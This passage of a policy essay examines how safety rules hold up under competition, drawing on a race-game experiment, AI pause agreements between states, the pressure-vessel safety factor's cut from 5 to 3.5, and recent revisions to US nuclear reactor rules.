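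Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and the clearest was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). A simpler analysis of all rounds together showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction. In the type of regression the researchers had originally planned, the effects of imitation and race position both narrowly missed statistical significance.

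Imitation therefore has moderate support, and falling behind is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a proper test. Neither result establishes a cause, because each player's moves depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. The players also faced no rule or regulator, and their Unsafe choices risked disaster only for themselves. Even so, the imitation suggests that one visible departure from an inspectable-design rule could lead people who had been complying to depart from it too.

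### Why states are harder to hold

A government can fine two competing firms in its own country, but states have no such authority above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a sovereign state's borders. In the two-firm game, replacing the firms with states removes the regulator and its expected sanction of 4. The players are then restrained only by the threat of retaliation and any trade penalties or other pressure that states can organise among themselves.

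States may also fear falling behind more than firms do. The same paper suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. If complying alone means military defeat, the 5 in the table becomes 0. A state whose rival has already left then gains 7 by leaving too, so the expected sanction would have to exceed 7 to make compliance the best choice in every case.

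A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), examines how long two rival states could keep an agreement to pause AI development. A state that pauses alone is exposed, but not immediately. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During a joint pause, though, both sides' computing power keeps growing, so a state that secretly resumed development would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six within two years. The monitoring needed to deter a state from secretly resuming becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

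These figures also describe an invented scenario, but the mechanism probably applies to design rules because generators would keep improving while the rule stayed the same. A state that secretly lifted the restriction in year five might therefore gain more than one that did so in year one.

Gan counts the cost of monitoring in money and staff, but omits a problem that Coe and Vaynman, whose work on arms control Gan cites, raised in 2020. They pointed out that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state's security. An inspectable-design rule would make this problem acute. Inspectors can check a pause on AI development largely by counting chips and auditing data centres. To check that people can understand a radar chip, however, inspectors have to understand it themselves, and a rival who understands it has a better chance of jamming the radar. Governments would probably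 insist on exempting military designs, for which even a small gain in performance may be very valuable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that states gain from racing at all. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and undermine safety research, while the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, would protect each side from domination at much lower risk. In terms of the two-firm game, they think leaving the rule while the rival complies is worth less than 10. If so, complying is the best response to a rival that complies, but each side still has to trust the other to comply.

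This argument is good when applied to a technology that could destroy whoever wins the race to build it. It gives a state much less reason to give up a radar chip that works 20% better for reasons nobody can explain, because the chip poses no comparable threat to its owner.

### When competition raises standards

So far the game has left out customers and courts, and both can make leaving the rule less profitable. A hospital that can't learn how a device works may buy a different one. Google, which uses its own scheduling software, wanted a scheduling rule its engineers could debug. Liability works much like a fine. If an unexplained design adds a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs its maker 80, the expected loss is 4 a year, which cancels the gain from being the only one to leave. But few people buying a phone will ask about its filters, and a court can make a firm pay only for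 harm that someone traces to the design, and only up to what the firm has.

Large markets with strict product standards can pull standards elsewhere up towards their own. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's lead on car emissions. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, contrast it with the "Delaware effect", named after the state that won the competition to register American companies by offering rules that suited their managers. They reviewed the research on trade and regulation and found little support for a general race to the bottom. One study they describe found that air quality had improved in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades of growing trade and investment. Part of the explanation was that most firms spent only modest sums on controlling pollution.

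A firm that wants to sell in a market with strict rules redesigns its product to comply. Making one version is cheaper than making two, so the firm may sell the stricter version at home as well. It then has a reason to lobby its own government for the same standard, because domestic rivals that never exported would have to redesign their products too.

A large country could change the two-firm game without a treaty by admitting only inspectable chips to its market, just as a port can refuse a substandard oil tanker. If exclusion costs a firm that leaves the rule more than two-sevenths of its profits, or about 29%, leaving no longer pays in either column of the table. The payoff from leaving drops from 14 to below 10 in one column and from 7 to below 5 in the other. A market that supplied a third of the industry's profits could therefore keep firms worldwide inside the rule.

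Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the effect likely. The standard should apply to products rather than to how they are made. The strict market should be large compared with the exporter's own, access to it should be worth more than the cost of complying, and the exporter's main foreign customers should have clearly stricter rules. An inspectable-design rule does not easily meet the first condition. As they note, citing Fritz Scharpf, steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one. Border inspectors similarly could not tell from a finished chip whether its design followed the rule, so they would need the design files as well.

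Car emissions meet all four conditions well, and the evidence there is fairly encouraging. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, scored developing countries' standards for new petrol cars between 1993 and 2008 on a scale from 0 to 4, following the steps of the European standards. Countries tended to have stricter standards if they exported more cars and parts to markets with strict standards, or if they had more foreign investment in their car industries. Perkins and Neumayer controlled for income and general openness to trade, among other things, but the result is still a correlation.

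Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, however, found that California had at best a minor influence on what other American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. The two findings are compatible, since much of the total spending on pollution control has nothing to do with traded products.

Carmakers avoid building separate engines for strict and lax countries because each version needs its own engineering and production line. AI may weaken part of this mechanism, since a design generator could produce an inspectable version for one market and an unexplained version for another at little extra design cost. A chipmaker would still have to pay to manufacture both, which favours a single version. A software company could ship both almost for free, so a strict market would have less influence over the programs that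 the company sells elsewhere.

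## Pressure vessels: a safety factor lowered from 5 to 3.5

The models of races use invented profits, so this section examines a real limit on design that has faced competition for decades. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels (tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure). Many American states and some federal agencies have made parts of the code law.

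The code sets a safety factor on tensile strength, the stress at which a steel breaks. With a factor of 5, a designer may load steel that breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch (psi) to only 14,000 psi. The factor was 5 before the Second World War, and ASME later lowered it to 4 and then, in 1999, to 3.5. Like an inspectable-design rule, the factor gives up some performance in return for protection against what engineers don't know, although it limits how thin a tank's walls may be rather than how unfamiliar its design may be. Foreign competitors also worked to looser limits.

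### What the factor does to a tank wall

Take a cylindrical tank with an inside radius of 50 inches that must hold 300 psi. Its steel breaks at 70,000 psi and has a yield strength, the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently, of 38,000 psi. The minimum wall thickness is

t = PR/(SE − 0.6P)

where P is the pressure, R the radius, S the stress the code allows and E the efficiency of the welds, which is 1 if they count as being as strong as the plate. At a factor of 4, S is 17,500 psi and t is 15,000/(17,500 − 180), or 0.87 inches.

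| Limit applied | Allowed stress (psi) | Wall (inches) | Pressure at which the wall yields (psi, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | 14,000 | 1.09 | 825 |
| Factor of 4 | 17,500 | 0.87 | 658 |
| Factor of 3.5 | 20,000 | 0.76 | 575 |
| Two-thirds of yield strength | 25,333 | 0.60 | 453 |

Going from 4 to 3.5 makes the wall about 13% thinner. On a tank 20 feet long, that saves about 2,400 pounds of steel.

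The last row comes from a separate rule that the allowed stress may not exceed two-thirds of the yield strength, however low the factor on tensile strength goes. For this steel, that limit applies once the tensile factor drops below 70,000/25,333, or about 2.76, and lowering the factor further saves nothing. Softer steels reach the limit at a higher factor. For example, a steel that breaks at 75,000 psi and yields at 30,000 has a maximum allowed stress of 20,000 psi, so lowering the factor from 4 to 3.5 raises its allowed stress by under 7% instead of 14%.

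### From 5 to 4

*Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, reprints a short history of these limits from a 1998 guide to the code by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder. According to the guide, ASME lowered the safety factor from 5 to 4 during the war to save steel. That change makes the wall of the tank above a fifth thinner.

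Engineers disagree about when the factor fell from 5 to 4. In DK44's forum thread *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, one engineer points to a wartime ruling, Code Case 979, that allowed a factor of 4 if the vessel met additional requirements. The ruling drew on good experience in the 1930s with boilers that could use a factor of 4 if they were inspected every year. Another engineer replies that the 1943 edition still limited the stress on several materials to one-fifth of their tensile strength, a factor of 5. In this account, the factor of 4 came from a separate 1934 code that ASME wrote with the American Petroleum Institute and merged with its own code in the early 1950s.

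Both accounts could be right if a factor of 4 began as an exception with conditions and became the general rule only after the war, though a forum is weak evidence for any of this. The conditions matter because a boiler with thinner walls and a yearly inspection may be as safe as a thicker one that nobody inspects. If the conditions lapsed when 4 became the general rule, that part of the change was erosion.

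### The study and the change of 1999

By the 1990s most other countries had no comparable factor on tensile strength and based their limits on yield strength alone, so their manufacturers could build thinner vessels. Bernstein and Yoder, quoted by Lower and colleagues, say that this put users of the ASME code at a disadvantage in world markets and led the code committees to reconsider the factor. *Hazardous Materials* (2013), a proposal from the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), says that ASME also adopted 3.5 in a later standard for transport tanks, because of the "economic advantage" of higher stresses and thinner vessels.

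In terms of the two-firm game, American manufacturers were complying while their rivals were not. The manufacturers stayed with the code, and in 1996 the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a research group close to the committees, was asked to study whether the factor could safely be lowered for everyone.

The resulting study, the Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998), reviews burst tests, failure records, how vessels fail, fabrication, materials, welding, inspection and foreign codes. It concludes that 3.5 is safe for ordinary vessels. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), which summarises an article in ASME's magazine, attributes the decision to better steelmaking, welding and inspection, and a better understanding of fracture. Bernstein and Yoder add better analytical methods, the quality-control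 systems that ASME imposed in 1973 and a long record of satisfactory service.

A better understanding of fracture is probably the best of these reasons. As PHMSA points out, fracture mechanics did not exist as an engineering discipline when ASME settled on a factor of 4. In its simplest form, the theory holds that a crack runs suddenly through the metal when the stress times the square root of the crack's length reaches a value that depends on the steel's toughness. Engineers can therefore calculate that raising the stress by 14%, as the lower factor allows, shortens the longest crack the wall can tolerate by 23% unless the steel is also 14% tougher. An engineer who knows this can specify tougher steel instead of relying on thicker walls, which was the only option in 1940.

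Better analysis is a less convincing reason for lowering the factor, because it doesn't make a vessel safer unless the designer uses it. *Finite Element Analysis of Pressure Vessels* (Jones, 1989) describes a computer study of a naval pump that took four or five people about six months in the 1960s. By 1989 one experienced person could do similar work in a month. But Jones also explains that designers of ordinary vessels still used the code's formulas, which don't show the stresses in detail.

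Publishing new stress tables for every material took time, so the committees used code cases, which are separate rulings that ASME can issue much faster than a revision of the code. One purpose of code cases is to provide rules "when the need is urgent" for materials or constructions that the code does not cover (ASME, 2017). Three cases, one for boilers and two for pressure vessels, introduced the higher stresses for some materials in mid-1998. The full change for ordinary vessels followed on 1 July 1999. Anyone who meets the terms of a code case can use it, so it is not a waiver. Code cases could still have become a way around the slower process, but the study was done before these three were issued.

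### Regulators that kept the old factor

Some jurisdictions were reluctant to accept the code cases or had no quick way to adopt them, so ASME's decision did not immediately apply everywhere. Federal rules for tank trucks lagged much further behind. *Hazardous Materials* (2003), from the US transport department's Research and Special Programs Administration, still described a factor of 4 that cargo tanks must keep throughout their lives. Ten years later, when PHMSA proposed letting manufacturers choose a standard based on 3.5, the ordinary rule was still 4.

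During the delay, the department issued special permits for individual tank designs with factors of 3.5 and even 3.0, and PHMSA found no incidents among these tanks that pointed to reduced safety. How reassuring this is depends on how many tanks there were. As a rule of thumb, if nothing fails in n combined years of service, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n a year (with 95% confidence). A thousand tanks with five years each without a failure would rule out only rates above 6 in 10,000 a year, which is not very reassuring for trucks carrying propane. The experience under these permits could therefore support the engineering argument only modestly.

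Indiana had to decide whether existing vessels could be judged by the new factor. Suppose the example tank was built under the old rule with a 0.87-inch wall, which has since corroded to 0.80 inches. The wall is now too thin for the old rule but thicker than the new minimum of 0.76 inches, so the owner could ask the state to accept the tank without repairs. According to the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations*, officials expected many such requests after the factor fell. The board decided that nobody could use a higher stress than the code had allowed when the vessel was built, and unanimously reaffirmed this in March 2007.

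That was a sensible decision because the case for 3.5 rested partly on modern steel and welding, which old tanks lack. A regulator who relaxes a rule because of new knowledge should check that the knowledge applies to the thing in question.

### The separate cut in Division 2

ASME has two main sets of rules for pressure vessels. Division 1 covers ordinary vessels, and its safety factor fell from 4 to 3.5. Division 2 allows thinner walls but requires the designer to calculate stresses throughout the vessel, including around supports and openings. Its factor started at 3.0, and according to an engineer in DK44's thread, it dropped to 2.4 in 2007.

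Lowering the factor from 3.0 to 2.4 is nominally a bigger step than the 1999 change, since it allows 25% more stress. For the example steel, it would raise the allowable stress from 23,333 psi to 29,167 psi, but the yield limit caps it at 25,333 psi, a gain of about 9%.

In *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study*, Oland, Lower and Rose (2017) compared the 1992 and 2015 editions of the code for PHMSA. They found that the newer Division 2 had stricter toughness rules and more comprehensive checks for fatigue, the weakening caused by repeated loading. The minimum pressure in the water test rose from 1.25 to at least 1.43 times the working pressure. The committee thus traded a lower safety factor for other safeguards in the same division of the code.

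The factor has not kept falling. In 1998 the Welding Research Council reported proposals for Division 2 factors as low as 1.8, and Bernstein and Yoder thought ASME might eventually drop the tensile factor. The committees stopped at 2.4, and in 2017 they split Division 2 into two classes, one of which went back to 3.0. Division 1 was still at 3.5 in the 2015 edition. Competition from Europe had continued, so it was not the only influence on the factor.

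### Accidents before and after

The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors collected accident reports from state authorities and insurers. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*, a reprint from the board's own bulletin, gives totals for 1992 to 2001, and yearly figures for 1999 to 2001 appear in ACHR News' *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents* and FMLink's *Boiler and pressure vessel injuries increase sharply, says report* (2002). Together they allow a rough comparison:

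| Average per year | 1992–1998 | 1999–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2,324 | 2,356 |
| Injuries | 68 | 82 |
| Deaths | 11.4 | 15.7 |

Deaths rose by more than a third, but this is weak evidence against the new factor, because the counts cover boilers and vessels of every age, and by the end of 2001 hardly any of them could have been designed to 3.5. The yearly figures also vary widely, with 9 deaths in 1998, 21 in 1999 and 14 in 2000. The National Board described deaths as alternately falling and rising each year from 1992 to 1996, well before the change.

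The causes are more informative. Human oversights or lack of knowledge, such as letting a boiler run low on water, accounted for 83% of accidents and 60% of deaths over the ten years. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* attributes only one of the 14 deaths in 2000 to faulty design or fabrication, although six remained unexplained. If walls were too thin for their working pressure, a longer record would probably show more failures in well-maintained vessels.

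Wall thickness matters even though people cause most accidents, because extra steel also protects against bad maintenance. If corrosion eats a quarter of an inch from the example tank, the older wall can still take about 2.9 times the working pressure before it bursts, and the newer wall about 2.4 times. Corrosion does destroy vessels. *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), a US Chemical Safety Board report on a 2017 explosion in St. Louis, lists corrosion, inspection and repair among its key issues.

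The old margin also covered mistakes in theory. Jones discusses a method that engineers had used for about 40 years to design the supports of horizontal tanks. Computer analysis eventually showed that the method was not very accurate, yet a vast number of tanks designed with it had run safely. Nobody had planned for that error, but the tanks had enough steel to absorb it. A committee that lowers a safety factor because the known dangers are under control also reduces the protection against unknown ones, and a review of known failures will tend to miss that loss.

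### Erosion or a relaxation earned by knowledge

Commercial pressure explains why the committees considered the cut in 1996, but it does not by itself show that they were wrong to make it. Whether the cut weakened the limit depends on whether ASME added an equivalent safeguard, and it mostly did. Oland and colleagues found stricter toughness requirements in the newer Division 1, as fracture theory implies there should be. The yield limit did not change in 1999, although the committees had loosened it from five-eighths to two-thirds, starting in the late 1970s.

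For ordinary vessels, the pressure in the water test also fell, from 1.5 to 1.3 times the working pressure. This loosened the rules little further, because the wall is also thinner and the test still stresses the example tank's steel to about 26,000 psi, the same as before. However, the test now proves a smaller margin over the working pressure.

The lower minimum for testing with air is more troubling, though it is a small erosion within an otherwise well-supported change. Some manufacturers test vessels with air instead of water, and Division 1 lowered the minimum pressure for this test from 1.25 to 1.1 times the maximum working pressure. The code allows the pressure to reach 1.21 times that maximum in a fire, so a vessel may face more pressure in a fire than it was tested at. The older minimum prevented this. Oland and colleagues still judged the two editions equally safe overall, but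 suggested that the regulator require a test at 1.21 times the maximum or more.

Their overall verdict deserves some caution because they compared the written rules, edition by edition, and did not measure failure rates. There was also a practical need for a favourable answer, because federal rules for liquefied gas plants still cited the 1992 edition, and inspectors would no longer approve new vessels built to it.

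Manufacturers had a reason to ask whether 4 was too high, but nobody had a similar reason to pay for a study of whether it was too low. If studies of the safety factor occasionally err, and industry commissions them only when it wants a lower number, the errors will add up in one direction. The best evidence against this worry is that ASME has sometimes tightened its limits. Bernstein and Yoder report that new data on steel at high temperatures occasionally led to significant cuts in the allowed stress.

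On balance, better knowledge largely justified the cut to 3.5, though competition determined when it happened. The wartime cut is harder to defend, because its main purpose was to save steel and the evidence on its conditions is poor.

### What an unexplained design would have to show

Developers could try to win acceptance in the same way for an AI design that nobody understands. This would be harder, because the pressure-vessel committees knew a great deal about how tanks fail. They could burst some tanks, examine the cracks in others, and use theory to apply what they learned to untested tanks. A single successful test was never enough. Jones describes an autoclave, a pressurised oven, that passed its water test in 1988 and then exploded in its first cycle in use, killing and injuring people.

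Most of this evidence is available for a strangely shaped steel part. Engineers can break several copies and check that they fail where the computed stresses are highest. They can also hold the part to a limit like the one on yield strength, which applies whatever the reason for its shape. A regulator might reasonably accept such a part even if nobody can say why the generator put a hole where it did.

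A record of safe service is harder to collect for generated designs than for tanks, because thousands of tanks share a few shapes, while a generator may produce a new design for every order. To show with 95% confidence that a design fails less than once in 10,000 years of use, its maker needs about 30,000 combined years of service without a failure, and that record is weak evidence about the next design if it works differently. Regulators could pool the records of many designs from one generator, but only if they had good reason to think the designs fail in similar ways.

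Where understanding is incomplete, the code can also require more steel. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the allowed stress depends partly on the degree of quality assurance, with a safety factor of 3 for nuclear parts and 5 for heating boilers. A regulator could set a similar scale for AI designs, with 3.5 for parts that reviewers can explain and 5 for the rest. Suppose an unexplained bracket needs 20% less steel than a conventional one at the same factor. At a factor of 5, it would need about 14% more steel than the conventional one at 3.5. The manufacturer could then profit from the bracket only by finding out why it works, which would make a generator that could explain its designs worth more than one that could not.

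Safety factors do not work for programs. Doubling the thickness of a vessel's wall roughly halves the stress in it, but no comparable change makes a wrong line of code half as dangerous. Using a program for fewer jobs or adding a simple separate check on its output may limit the damage, but neither provides a margin that engineers can calculate. A regulator of unexplained software would therefore have to rely much more on proofs or on people who can read the code.

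## Nuclear reactors: long-lived safety rules and their revision in 2025 and 2026

The pressure-vessel code limits how thin a wall may be. American reactor rules are closer to an inspectable-design rule, because they require designers to leave room for inspectors to examine the parts. That requirement dates from the early 1970s and is still in force, but since May 2025 the US government has been rewriting many of the rules around it to get new reactors built faster. These revisions test how well safety rules survive when a government badly wants the technology they slow down.

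### Room to examine the parts

Water-cooled reactors run at high pressure, and cracks can grow in the vessel, pipes and welds that contain it. Inspectors search for cracks with ultrasound while the plant is shut down, but they can't examine a weld blocked by concrete or other pipes. The regulation 10 CFR 50.55a addresses this at the design stage. Under its current text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), water-cooled plants with construction permits from July 1974 or later must have their main pressure-bearing components "designed and provided with the access necessary" for the examinations that ASME's code requires before and during service. Plants with permits from 1971 to mid-1974 need this access only for the two most important of three classes of component. Operators of older plants must meet the inspection requirements "to the extent practical".

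The access requirement excludes layouts that may run perfectly well, such as a pipe threaded through a narrow gap to save space, purely because nobody could check them. An inspectable-design rule would do the same. The access requirement is less demanding, though, because an inspector with an ultrasound probe has to recognise a crack but doesn't need to know why the designer put the weld there.

Access for inspection is also hard to add after a plant is built. Operators must follow newer editions of the inspection code throughout a plant's life, but the regulation exempts them from newer requirements on design and access. Moving a pipe that runs through a concrete wall would be extremely expensive. A rule requiring inspectable designs would face the same difficulty with designs already in use. A state that waited ten years to adopt such a rule might have to tolerate the unexplained chips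 and programs from those years for as long as they lasted.

### When inspection is impractical

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can grant a waiver, called relief, when an operator finds a required examination impractical. The operator must base its case on difficulties it met while trying to comply. The NRC may then grant relief if that is lawful, serves the public interest and does not endanger life, property or national security, and it may require an alternative. According to Courthouse News, staff consider what kinds of damage are likely in the part to be examined, what would happen if the part failed, and whether other inspections could make up for the gap.

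An operator can also propose an alternative method, but may not use it until an NRC official authorises it. The operator has to show that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the normal rule would cause hardship without a matching gain in safety. Prior approval is sounder than relief, because an operator can apply for relief up to 12 months after an inspection period ends. These periods typically last about ten years, so the NRC may learn years later that a weld went unexamined.

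On certain nozzle welds, approved ultrasound methods may not reach the whole volume. The regulation lets the operator, with prior approval, examine what it can and calculate what would happen if the rest contained the largest crack that could fit there. If the probe covers 2.4 inches of a 3-inch weld, for example, the engineers assume a crack 0.6 inches deep. They can then use fracture mechanics to predict what a crack of that size will do. Nobody has a comparable theory of the worst fault that 600 lines of unread code could contain.

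Knowledge of how reactors fail has made the rules stricter in places. The NRC does not accept everything in ASME's code. Recent editions let an operator accept certain flaws found before start-up if analysis shows they are harmless, but 50.55a prohibits this. The regulation also adds inspections of nickel alloys that are prone to cracking. If a leaking part has a crack running around it, the operator must examine at least as many similar parts as leaked. If any of those has such a crack, the operator must examine all the rest.

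### Controls simple enough to test completely

Reactors have redundant control channels, so that one can shut the reactor down if another fails. Software can undermine this protection when the channels share a program, because a single mistake can disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million emergencies. But if both run the same program, and it contains a mistake that disables them in one emergency in 10,000, the reactor loses its protection about a hundred times as often.

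In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy on common-cause failures (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). If a shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup, one different enough that it was unlikely to have the same fault. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2012), guidance for the staff who review digital controls, describes two ways for designers to avoid further analysis. They could build enough diversity into the protection system, for example by running two channels on one kind of digital system and two on another. Or they could make a device so simple that they could test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states, and check every output.

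Complete testing removes the need for a theory of the device. Someone who had checked every entry in Worden's multiplication table would not need to know where it came from. A complete-testing requirement also limits complexity better than a cap on lines of code, because it depends directly on what people can check.

It is very strict, though. A device with 10 on/off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible input combinations, which take about a second to check at a thousand tests a second. Checking every combination takes 12 days with 30 inputs and 585 million years with 64. If the device has memory, testing takes even longer, because its response also depends on what happened earlier.

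The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) kept this route but noted that only a few relatively simple digital systems can be tested fully. Many operators that wanted modern controls therefore needed diverse systems. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, argues that diverse systems make a plant more complex, divert resources from more important safety work and still miss some kinds of common-cause failure (NEI 2023).

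The commissioners loosened the policy in May 2023. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant can leave out the diverse backup if it shows that a common-cause failure would add little risk, or that other measures would prevent the failure or limit the damage. Dorman, writing for the NRC's staff, had proposed most of this. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of independent experts, called the proposal reasonable.

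Dorman conceded that engineers had too little experience to estimate the probability of these failures reliably, so the staff planned to use deliberately pessimistic figures. For example, a program might control a pump that the plant needs once in 100 years, with a separate manual system that would fail to replace the pump once in 10,000 attempts. Even if the program never works, it adds only one accident in a million years. Engineers can calculate this from how the plant would respond to the program's failure, without understanding the program itself.

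If a plant passes such a calculation, leaving out the backup reduces safety only slightly. But the commissioners went further than their staff on the separate controls in the main control room, which the old policy required so that people could operate critical safety functions by hand. The institute asked the NRC to let applicants use risk calculations for these controls too. The staff considered that impractical, because without the controls nobody could take over by hand if a shared fault disabled the digital system. The final policy lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant has "a commensurate level of safety". Whether this weakens the rule depends on how strictly reviewers interpret those words.

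### What kept the rules in place

The operator of an American reactor needs an NRC licence to run it and can't move it abroad to escape the rules, as a chip firm might move its design office. Overseas plants with looser rules can't take its customers, because they can't send electricity across an ocean. For decades, US law also kept foreign companies from controlling a reactor licence. Many owners were regulated utilities that could pass approved safety costs on to their customers. Some plants later closed after losing money competing with cheap gas, but no American power reactor could undercut another by following a weaker safety standard.

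Operators would also have trouble hiding a breach. NRC inspectors have worked full time at the plants since the late 1970s, and ASME's code requires independent inspectors, who often work for insurers, to check that the examinations take place. If they find a serious problem, the plant may have to stay shut. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut. In the two-firm game, this amounts to a large fine with a high chance of detection.

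Operators also have reasons to watch one another. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes all operators contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant. Its ratings can affect insurance premiums. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every plant, so the companies share the kind of danger that makes restraint stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

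It is hard to say which of these protections mattered most, because they applied to nearly every American plant at once. They all restrain companies, but none stops a government from changing the rules.

### The executive order and the Energy Department's new rules

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale and license reactors faster. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that Trump wants to quadruple nuclear power production because demand for electricity is surging, partly because of AI data centres. A year after the order, the NRC (2026) counted 27 planned sets of rules, of which five were final and seven were proposals. It had also issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades.

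The pressure began before the order. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed up nuclear licensing, with support from both parties. In January 2025 the NRC revised its mission statement to include enabling nuclear technology as well as keeping it safe.

The Department of Energy could move faster than the NRC because it regulates its own reactors partly through internal orders, which it can rewrite without public comment. These orders had applied to a handful of reactors on government land until a pilot programme extended them to experimental commercial designs. The programme aimed to start at least three of these reactors by 4 July 2026. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) found that the department had rewritten more than a dozen orders and shown them to the companies but not to the public. The rewrite cut over 750 pages,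 leaving about a third of the original length. Seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages became a single 23-page order.

The old orders required a "cognizant system engineer" for each critical safety system, a designated person responsible for understanding it. The new orders don't require anyone to hold this job, and Brumfiel mentions no replacement. Someone with that duty can report that a system has become too complicated for anyone to follow, so on this evidence, dropping the requirement eroded the safety rules.

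The changes in wording are harder to excuse than the cuts in page count, since a short order can be as strict as a long one. The department used to prohibit discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, with limited exceptions, but the new order only says that companies should avoid them. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had dismissed, doubted that the cuts would even simplify reviews, because the detailed requirements had shown companies how to comply.

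The department made the orders public by February 2026, a month after Brumfiel's report. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department described the early copies as part of an "iterative effort" and said that the new rules maintained safety and security standards. But the copies NPR had seen bore the word "Approved" on their covers. Officials were using the orders to review designs before outside engineers had a chance to criticise the rules.

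### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

For about 50 years, American operators have had to keep radiation doses under fixed limits and also as far below them as they reasonably could. The second duty is called ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable". On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits. Operators would instead take specified precautions, which would become stricter as a worker's possible dose approached the limit.

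The NRC (2026) concluded that ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit, and described the limits as well below the levels with known health effects. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that designers of new reactors can't tell how much shielding will count as reasonable. Some independent experts sympathize with this view. Kathryn Huff, who led the Energy Department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that people had often applied ALARA more stringently than "reasonable" implies.

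The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, considers the proposal inconsistent. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), UCS notes that the NRC kept the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose, even one below the legal limit, raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Suppose a worker's annual dose rises from 2 millisieverts to 20, still within the US limit of 50, and stays there for 20 years. Under this model, at a common estimate of 5% per 1,000 millisieverts, the extra 360 millisieverts add about 1.8 percentage points to the worker's risk of dying from cancer.

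Nobody knows whether doses would rise that much. Nieh expects little change at existing plants, which already have shielding and procedures in place. New plants are more worrying. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told Brumfiel that removing ALARA could let companies build reactors with less concrete shielding and have staff work longer shifts. Using less concrete would save a company money once but expose its workers to higher doses for as long as the plant runs.

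The critics have the better argument on safety. Ambiguity does burden designers, but the NRC could reduce it by setting how much an operator must spend to avoid a given dose. If the linear model is right, dropping ALARA would remove a protection that prevents some cancers. The new precautions would replace it mainly for workers whose doses come near the limit. The change was still a proposal in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

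### Borrowed approvals and narrower reviews

In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that links the Energy Department's looser orders to ordinary commercial licensing. If the Energy or War Department has authorised and tested a reactor design, an applicant can cite that authorisation as evidence that the design performs its safety functions. The executive order had called for the NRC to review only risks from the new use, not risks the departments had already addressed.

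According to the NRC, the final rule requires applicants to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies the NRC's own requirements and to account for any changes in the design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC received 136 comments and responded by clarifying that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement.

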